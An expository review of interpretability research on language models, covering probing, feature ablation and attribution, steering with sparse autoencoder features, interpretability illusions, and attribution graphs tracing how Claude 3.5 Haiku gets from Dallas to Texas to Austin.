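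A network can hold easily extracted information that is useless for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. Probes still read tense from these networks with 78–83% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Accuracy was about the same for networks trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to 61–63%, and again it made little difference whether tense could help with the task.

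Ravichander and colleagues then tested networks on an artificial task, determining whether two strings of a's and b's started with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe could detect its presence well above chance. The probe did worse on smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information.

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses some information is to remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions the probe relied on from BERT's final vectors, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with about 94% of the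 time before any deletion. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Word prediction after deleting the property | Word prediction after deleting random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
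| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries easily, but BERT predicted words just as well after this information was deleted. Part of speech was about as easy to decode, and deleting it made BERT's predictions much worse. Grammatical relations had the lowest probe accuracy, and deleting them hurt predictions the most, though this meant removing so many directions that removing random ones was nearly as bad. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much BERT's predictions depended on the property.

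The result for phrase boundaries doesn't rule out that BERT used them in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues point out. They also repeated the test with the target word hidden, as it mostly is during BERT's training. Deleting information about where phrases start and end then lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. The same information can therefore go unused in one setting and matter slightly in another, so anyone claiming that a model uses a feature has to specify the input.

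Neuroscientists had a similar argument about brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) reject the "decoder's dictum", the principle that decodable information is strong evidence of what a pattern of brain activity represents. In one of their examples, classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from a region called MT, even though most cells in MT encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion. A classifier will use any difference between conditions, including differences that the brain does not use.

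### Attribution

For SAE features, the equivalent of deleting a property is ablation. To estimate its effect by attribution, researchers choose an output token A and a baseline token B and take the difference of their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

m(x) = logit(A) − logit(B)

If m changed in a straight line as x changed, ablating feature i, which subtracts fᵢ(x) dᵢ from x, would lower m by exactly:

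attributionᵢ = (∇m(x) · dᵢ) fᵢ(x)

Here ∇m(x) is the gradient, a vector of the rates at which m changes with each number in the residual stream. Its dot product with the feature's direction measures how sensitive the later layers are to that direction, and the activation fᵢ(x) measures how far the residual stream extends along it. Attribution is fast because one gradient calculation works for all the features.

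An invented case shows why the strongest feature may not matter most. Let A be "Sacramento" and B be "Albany", and let the gradient be (0.05, 2). A basketball feature has the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 10. A California feature has the direction (0, 1) and an activation of only 1. Their attributions are:

basketball: 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

California: 2 × 1 = 2

The California feature is a tenth as active as the basketball feature but has four times the effect on m, the natural log of the ratio between the probabilities of "Sacramento" and "Albany". Removing the basketball feature would divide that ratio by about 1.6, and removing the California feature would divide it by about 7.4.

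The estimate fails when the model's response is far from linear. Suppose a later layer adds f, capped at 3, to the logit difference. If f is 5, a small change in f has no effect, so the gradient and the attribution are zero, although ablating the feature would lower the difference by 3. Ablation can also be misleading. If the layer instead adds f + g, with the same cap, and both features are at 5, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lowers the difference by 3. By the definition above, neither feature is used on this input, even though the answer depends on the pair.

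Templeton and colleagues tested how well attribution and activation correlate with the effect of ablating a feature on two prompts. The correlation was about 0.81 for attribution and 0.12 for activation.

One of the two prompts was 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels', with "sad" as the answer and "happy" as the baseline. The two features with the largest effects respond to a wish to be alone and to sadness. The feature for wanting to be alone also had the highest average activation, excluding features that respond to the start of the text. But the next two by activation respond to "be" in phrases like "want to be" and to the word "alone". These two reflect the wording of the prompt, and we learn little from them about how Sonnet inferred John's mood from his remark.

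### The Kobe Bryant prompt

The other prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento, which Sonnet knew. As the baseline, the researchers took Albany, the capital of New York, because it was Sonnet's most likely alternative among capitals that are a single token. They ablated every active feature from the SAE with about 1 million features. The five with the largest effects were features for:

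- Kobe Bryant
- California
- capitals
- Los Angeles
- the Los Angeles Lakers

Attribution identified the same five features in a different order. Someone looking only at activations would probably have missed most of the reasoning. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation across the prompt, the California feature 97th and the Los Angeles feature 162nd. The ten features with the largest ablation effects included eight of the ten with the highest attribution but only three of the ten most active.

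The Los Angeles feature also shows how loosely a label can fit. The passages that activate it most strongly include telephone numbers with Los Angeles area codes and web addresses at a Los Angeles university, and Templeton and colleagues call it both the "Los Angeles" feature and the "Los Angeles area code" feature. The prompt contains no area code, so "Los Angeles" better describes what the feature was doing there.

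To test whether these features mattered only because they are connected with Bryant in general, the researchers asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the expected continuation. The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features now had little effect. They may have been inactive, or later layers may not have used them, but either way their importance depended on the question as well as on the person, which makes this comparison stronger evidence than the original ranking alone.

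The experiment supports the claim that the model used these features on this input, but it does not show the path the model took. The five features look like steps in a chain from Bryant to the Lakers, Los Angeles, California and Sacramento, but they all come from the same layer, so none of them can have caused another. Earlier layers had already activated the California feature. They may have done so through the Lakers, through Los Angeles or directly from Bryant's name, and ablating features in the middle of the model cannot show which.

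Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat cherry-picked". With other baseline tokens, the top features included some less relevant ones, which represented trivia questions or places in general. They suspect that such features lead Sonnet to continue with the name of a city rather than another phrase. A feature that raises the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" equally cancels out when Albany is the baseline, but not when the baseline is the average over all tokens. Which features count as used therefore depends on the baseline the researcher chooses. On some other prompts, the method mostly found features for the input's wording or for the output itself, perhaps because the interesting steps happened in layers that the SAE did not cover.

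In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured a simpler kind of effect in larger samples. They used the weights of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to find features whose directions promote a coherent group of output tokens, such as "frozen", "freezing" and "ice". In each layer they tested, they ablated 100 of these features, each on the prompt where it was most active. The median change in the logit of the feature's main token was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer. They compared each feature with another that was active at the same position and contributed equally to the residual stream, but did not promote a coherent group of tokens. For these comparison features, the median change was between 0.02 and 0.13.

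Two equally active features can therefore have very different effects on a given token. But Liu and Deng tested each feature where it was strongest, so their results are weak evidence of how it is used at ordinary strengths. Only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models met their criterion, and the others may have effects that don't show up in a single token's logit. For example, a feature can change which earlier positions the next layer attends to.

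### Whether an unused feature represents anything

Suppose a California feature is reliably active on text about California, but no later layer uses it. Philosophers disagree about whether the feature would represent California.

According to one tradition, to represent something is to carry information about it. Smoke carries information about fire whether or not anyone sees it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on this view, what a probe finds can count as a representation, and there is no special barrier to language models representing the world. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that machine learning researchers commonly speak this way, which lets them study the properties of internal states without first settling what the states do. A related argument comes from engineering, where a developer adapting a model to a new task needs the right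 information in a usable form, whether or not the original model used it.

The drawback of this view is that almost everything represents something. In Baker and colleagues' example, a heart rate would represent a person's anxiety. The view also has trouble accounting for error. If a brain area responds to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces, it carries information about "face or outlet" and is never wrong. By the same reasoning, a bridge feature that is also active on Alcatraz would correctly represent "bridge or Alcatraz".

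Other philosophers tie representation to use. *Teleosemantics* describes monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls represent leopards, eagles and snakes because those are the dangers for which the listeners' responses are appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on such theories, content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use or produce a representation.

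Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned this idea into tests for language models. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle be wrong. Testing the second condition calls for an ablation. The third matters because people often want to explain a model's mistakes. If BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, a researcher may suggest that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT can misrepresent a word. Harding regards the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts the same three conditions.

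A feature may affect the output and still not count as used. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) reports the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that researchers call practically any causal step between a network's input and output a representation, which makes the word meaningless. Yetman's own account requires that the system can use the information in a way that fits its content. A map of Toronto can guide a walk through the city, but it can also soak up spilled milk, and then the street plan is irrelevant. Similarly, ablating a California feature could lower the score of "Sacramento" just by disturbing the residual stream. The question about Bryant's rivals is some evidence against this, because the California feature affected the answer when the state was relevant and had little effect when it wasn't.

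Accounts based on use do not require a feature to be used every time it is active. A leopard call that no monkey hears is still a leopard call, because of how monkeys normally respond to such calls. Similarly, a California feature that contributes nothing to one answer can represent California if later layers use it for other answers. Only a feature that later layers never use would fail the condition.

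Baker and colleagues think the two views suit different kinds of research and do not choose between them. The choice matters less than one might expect for explaining a particular answer, because someone who says that an unused California feature represents California must still find another explanation for why the model wrote "Sacramento".

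## What steering a feature proves and what it does not

When Templeton and colleagues ablated features on the Kobe Bryant prompt, they tested what those features did on that prompt. Steering turns a feature up instead, often in text where it was inactive. The argument that researchers draw from it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers fixed the feature's label by looking only at what activates it.
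2. Forcing the feature up changes the model's output in line with the label.
3. So the model uses the feature as the label describes.

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum made Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They call such results "compelling evidence" that their labels for the features match how the model uses them.

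In May 2024, Anthropic let the public try this for 24 hours with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. The model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll when a user asked how to spend $10, and it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day when a user wanted a love story. Anthropic stressed that it had not used a hidden prompt to make the model play a part, and had not retrained it. The company described the change as "precise, surgical" and said finding and altering features made it more confident that it was beginning to understand how language models work.

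The first premise is true of the bridge feature, whose label came from the text that activated it. It provides less support when researchers steer many features and report only those that behave as labelled, because some will match by chance. The second premise and the step to the conclusion need more testing.

### How often the output follows the label

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering with 500 feature labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The goal was to make the models write about the labelled concepts while following ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The study also measured how well each method detects a concept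 in text, using the probability that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen for its detection | 0.157 | 0.917 |
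| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Difference in means, about the simplest way to get a steering direction, subtracts the model's average vector on texts without the concept from its average vector on texts with it. This method still did better than SAE features.

The ranking matters little for the argument from steering, because prompting came first and nobody treats a successful prompt as evidence about a particular feature. It matters more that the typical labelled feature steered so poorly, and that a direction that reliably detects a concept need not produce it. The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods. Choosing SAE features for their detection raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

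Poor labels may explain part of the SAE result. Wu and colleagues note that the labels came from an automatic pipeline that favours single tokens over abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced them with tags that people had given to their own posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They matched a feature to a tag if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag but not in other posts. With these labels, steering Gemma 2 9B scored close to LoRA for several forums, though still below prompting. One step of the method took into account a feature's likely effect on the output, but leaving it out made only a modest difference, and features chosen only for what activates them still steered in line with their labels.

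This restores some support for the second premise, but only for certain features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) gives each feature two scores, both based on the tokens that its direction promotes. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the feature is steered. Features with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's method may do better because it looks for features that stay active throughout a text on a topic, whereas a feature can get a high input score by responding to a few particular words.

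A label can also predict the effect of steering at one strength but not at another. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B whose label says it concerns the model disclaiming human feelings and comparing itself with humans. When the researchers subtracted the feature's direction at about a quarter of the residual stream's usual length, disclaimers fell from 97% of answers to 61%, which fits the label. But all 36 answers were also written in the first person plural ("we"), compared with 6% before, which the label doesn't predict. The text was as varied as before, so the steering had not broken the model's output. Complete switches like this, without damage to the text, may be uncommon. A screen of 50 features in Qwen3 1.7B found no others, although steering strong enough to change the model's style had usually damaged the text already.

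The usual checks can miss this damage. At one steering strength in Qwen, a standard detector of loops and very short answers flagged none of 96 outputs, but only 12 passed a stricter test for repeated phrases, compared with 89 without steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that steering a single feature usually causes side effects. Simple statistics of the feature can predict them, but the best predictor varies by model.

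Failed steering is also weak evidence. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports steering three candidate reasoning features in Gemma 3 12B. Steering one feature left accuracy on a mathematics competition at 26.7%, while steering the other two lowered it to 20.0% and 10.0%. On difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The paper does not treat either success or failure at steering as reliable evidence, because simple changes of wording can raise scores on these benchmarks without engaging any reasoning mechanism. Steering can also fail because of a coding error. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs on a toy model, the code at first pushed one feature in the wrong direction, and the model's ReLU clipped the result, so the measured effect was exactly zero.

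### Random directions of the same size

Any large enough change to a model's residual stream will change what the model writes. To show that the feature's direction matters, researchers need to compare the effect of steering along it with the effect of steering along random directions that change the residual stream by the same amount.

*Steering grids* tested steering in Qwen with 50 random directions. Each changed the residual stream about as much as the strongest single-feature steering did, and lowered the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. Random steering also changed the subject of some answers, for example to the origin of the universe, but the model mostly kept to its task. In a smaller pilot, 31 of 40 recipes for tomato soup still had a normal structure and contained tomato or olive oil.

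A change of subject therefore supports a feature's label only if equally large random pushes rarely cause the same change. For the bridge feature, such pushes would presumably make Sonnet write about the Golden Gate Bridge very rarely, which supports the label. This control matters more for vaguer labels, such as "contemplation" or "uncertainty", because many kinds of disturbed text might seem to fit them.

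### Values the model never reaches by itself

Ten times a feature's maximum is a value that the researchers never saw the model produce. In the Qwen experiments, the strongest steering made the residual stream vector 1.57 times as long and turned it by about 50 degrees. Later layers were trained on nothing like this, so their response may reveal little about what they do with ordinary activations.

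*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that even milder interventions can push a model's vectors outside their natural range. Suppose the natural vectors fill a circle of radius r around some centre. Relative to that centre, (r, 0) and (0, r) are natural. But if a researcher combines the first number of one with the second number of the other, the result is (r, r), which lies 1.41r from the centre, outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found such departures for several common methods, including SAE reconstructions without steering.

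They do not conclude that these experiments are worthless. The unnatural part of a vector does no harm if the later layers ignore it. It is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs do not, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. The pathway matters if the goal is to learn how Sonnet normally answers questions about San Francisco, but not if the goal is only to get a model that talks about bridges.

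### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a silent pathway could mislead a researcher. Their example concerns activation patching, which copies part of the internal activity from one run of a model into another. They built a tiny network that outputs whatever number x it receives. Its three hidden units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is:

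y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only the third unit carries the number to the output. The first has no connection to the output, and the second is always zero, although it would affect the output if it weren't.

With an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the first run from the second along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes units 1 and 2, changes the hidden units to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output the network gives for an input of 5, even though unit 3, which carries the input, is still at 1. The patch used the difference between the inputs in unit 1, which is disconnected from the output, to switch on unit 2, which is normally dormant. A researcher who saw the output change might wrongly conclude that the patched direction carries the input.

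Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. Each test sentence mentions two people, such as Mary and John, and stops just before naming the person John gave something to, so the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to have a desired effect on the output. They applied it to an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. Patching along the direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching the entire MLP slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

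A direction in the residual stream did much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average in favor of the wrong name, and by 127.5% after the same kind of removal. Makelov and colleagues therefore consider the residual stream less prone to the problem. The bridge feature comes from the residual stream, so by their account it is less likely to be affected.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the removal test also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, patching along the third unit gives the correct output of 5. By their calculation, removing the part that the output weights ignore lowers this to 1.8, so the test would classify the true pathway as an illusion. If the remaining part is first rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the output is 5 again,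 but the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then also gives 5. Either way, the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues describe the distinction in their toy example as artificial, because rotating the hidden units would swap the roles of the directions.

Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction, and they regard this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of about half matters even if it rarely changes the prediction, because three such components together would change it. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" because they see a direction that works in this way as a real fact about the network's geometry. That is fair, but the argument from steering depends on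 what the network normally does, and this fact shows only what it can do.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tried to find out how often real models contain such pathways. They planted hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. On a task about "he" and "she", DAS usually found the pathways. When the pathways worked by pushing individual neurons outside their normal range, they accounted for 81–100% of DAS's successes. Looking for vectors far from the model's natural activity did not expose these cases. On this task, successes through a hidden pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activity than genuine ones.

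The results were much better in the unmodified models. Liu and Chen tested ordinary interventions, including one close to steering that added up to five times the average difference between two classes, and at most 0.8% of any method's successes depended on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5 7B for directions that avoided the obvious one. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement showed signs of a wrong mechanism, though Liu and Chen could not confirm it. Their check caught 80–94% of the planted cases in which single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of values was abnormal.

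The danger seems greatest for directions that researchers optimise to change the output. SAE training does not do this, since its loss depends only on reconstruction and sparsity. But researchers who try many features and keep the ones that steer best reintroduce some of that optimisation. Clamping a feature at ten times its maximum is also a stronger intervention than the ones Liu and Chen tested, so their low figures do not show that the danger is low for Golden Gate Claude.

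### Sufficient, necessary and redundant

Even if steering uses the model's normal pathway, it shows only that turning the feature up is enough to produce an effect. To learn whether the feature is necessary for an answer, a researcher has to remove it where it is naturally active. If a user asks Sonnet about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, the model could write about it through other features even with the bridge feature set to zero.

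Removing a feature may change nothing because other features compensate for its absence. *Steering grids* includes an example with three features in Qwen, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them at moderate strength left unrelated tasks, such as writing recipes, intact. Suppressing all three at once produced recipes with a normal layout but meaningless codes in place of ingredients.

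This pattern appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions of matching size. Suppressing five other sets of three features damaged the text in other ways, but none of those 360 outputs showed the pattern. Removing the features one at a time would not have revealed their combined effect. The experiment subtracted a fixed amount of each direction, which can push a feature below zero, so it is a harsher test than ablation.

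### The best defence, and when steering supports a claim of use

Defenders of the argument can reply that none of this explains why the output matches the label so well. Researchers named the bridge feature from text that activated it, and when they turned it up where it had been inactive, Sonnet wrote about that bridge. Chance or general damage to the model is unlikely to produce such a specific match. The most obvious explanation is that later layers use the feature's direction as a signal for the bridge. They are unlikely to have learned to do so unless they received a similar signal in ordinary use.

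This argument makes some connection between the feature and the model's normal processing very likely, but the connection can be looser than the label suggests. Suppose that later layers read a different direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the bridge feature's, and that activations along both directions normally reach the same maximum. Clamping the bridge feature at ten times its maximum then pushes the other direction to 10 × 0.3 = 3 times its own maximum, which may be enough to make every answer about bridges. At a typical natural activation of a fifth of the maximum, the same overlap contributes only 0.06 of the maximum, which may be too little to affect the later layers. The steered answers would match the label because the two directions overlap, but the feature would still have little influence on ordinary answers.

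Steering supports the stronger claim, that the model uses the feature as labelled, under these conditions:

- The researchers fix the label before they steer, and report the features that fail as well as those that succeed.
- The effect already appears at strengths that the feature reaches naturally, while the text is still coherent.
- Random directions of the same size do not produce it.
- It recurs across different prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes measuring this consistency, and notes that a feature can make a coherent contribution without always promoting the same words.
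- Ablating the feature where it is naturally active has the opposite effect, either alone or together with features that could replace it.

The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used a feature labeled in advance, but turned it up far beyond its natural range. Turning a feature up also cannot show what happens when it is removed. A better experiment replaces the features active on one prompt with those from a similar prompt and checks whether the answer changes to match. Researchers have done this by replacing Texas features with California features.

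## Tracing the path from a place name to an answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Or training on enough similar sentences might have led it to connect Dallas with Austin directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which it does, partly by replacing Texas features with California features.

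The same question came up with the Kobe Bryant prompt, but features from a single layer were not enough to answer it. Tracing a path requires features from every layer and a way to calculate how much each one contributes to later ones. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this that produces an attribution graph for a single prompt.

### The replacement model

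The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, which stands in for the model's MLPs. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

Here E(ℓ) is a table of learned weights, and JumpReLU leaves a number alone if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The features then predict the output of the MLP at layer ℓ:

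ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

The weights D(k→ℓ) determine what the features of layer k write at layer ℓ, so a feature that reads the residual stream early can write to every later layer. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers. An average of 235 are active at each token, and the reconstruction error is 21.7%.

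Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model, but its errors compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a smaller, 18-layer model, using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of these prompts.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. At each layer and token, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect later features but have no inputs and no interpretation. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token position takes from each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The local model's output then matches the original's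 exactly, but the corrections guarantee this, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

Freezing these parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold is applied. In an invented example, a Texas feature has a threshold of 1. A Dallas feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "state" feature with activation 3 and weight 0.1 contributes 0.3, and an error node contributes 0.4. The total of 2.7 is above the threshold, so the Texas feature is active at 2.7. The Dallas feature contributes 74% of that input.

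Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. For each node, they take the absolute values of the incoming edges and scale them into shares that sum to 1. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply the shares along each path and add the results. Suppose the Texas feature supplies half of the input to "Austin" and the Dallas feature supplies 10% directly. Dallas's share of the input to Texas is 0.74, so its total influence is 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.47. Keeping only the most influential nodes typically leaves a tenth of them and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

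A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers label the features and group those that seem to play the same role on this prompt into a "supernode". One feature in the Texas group, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas. Its legal meaning is irrelevant to the question about Dallas, but the feature still helps to represent the state. Such judgements are subjective, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could replace them.

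### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers call "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate a "say Austin" group, and both also raise the score of "Austin" directly. Dallas features also have direct positive connections to Austin features, which bypass Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model performs real two-step reasoning, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, alongside this shortcut.

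A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their natural activations, which is a stronger intervention than ablation. They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring the results. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected Texas. Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku continue with something other than a capital. The state and the request for a capital therefore affect the answer through largely separate routes.

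For the swap, the researchers first traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The graph had the same shape, with California features where the Texas ones had been. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is better evidence than ordinary steering, because the model named California's capital rather than just mentioning California. We would expect this if a later step takes a state and returns its capital. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the shortcut was presumably still promoting "Austin". But the swap doesn't show how strong the two routes normally are, because the researchers chose how far to push each group.

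Some other swaps worked only with stronger injections, and in these the injected features represented places that are not US states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit active on the original prompt. If so, the second step is less general than "take any territory and return its capital". It may be adapted to states, or to the kind of representation that the word "state" in the prompt calls for.

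Only some of the agreement between the graph and these experiments tests the graph. The researchers hold the altered activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph automatically. They also typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. Changes in the model's answer are the strongest evidence, because the procedure does not guarantee them.

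### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and the researchers say even these cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas experiment is therefore good evidence that Haiku can use an intermediate step, but weak evidence of how often it does.

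Some of the failures occur because the method freezes attention patterns, taking as given which earlier tokens the model attends to. Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended by choosing option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show why the model chose it over the other options, because that depended on attention. Graphs also leave out inactive features, although an answer can depend on one feature keeping another off, as when a familiar name suppresses features for declining to answer.

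The most serious risk is that the replacement model reaches the same output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original. The effects were similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for a single step than for a long chain.

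Cross-layer transcoders can also make a chain look shorter than it is. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other in the longer one.

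The sparsity penalty may encourage a transcoder to shorten a two-step computation to one step, because doing so can lower the penalty. The penalty for each feature is λ tanh(c‖D‖a), where a is the feature's activation, c is a constant and ‖D‖ is the length of the vector formed by joining all the vectors the feature writes. Suppose that c and a are 1 and that each written vector has length 1. If a Dallas feature writes "Texas" and a second feature then writes "Austin", the total penalty is 2λ tanh(1), or 1.52λ. If the Dallas feature writes both, ‖D‖ is √2 and the total penalty is 0.89λ.

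This has a limit, because a Dallas feature that output "Austin" at every mention of Dallas would make large errors in texts unrelated to capitals. Still, some of the direct connection from Dallas to Austin might come from the transcoder rather than Haiku.

### The same circuit in open models

Haiku's weights, like Sonnet's, are private. According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented the method for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

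Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from Meta, seems to have much the same circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the model 50 questions like the one about Dallas and traced its own neurons instead of transcoder features. On the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made it name the capitals of other states. On most of the 50 questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

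The groups match those in Haiku even though the model and the units of analysis are different, so the circuit is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder. But the researchers chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, knowing which groups the earlier study had found.

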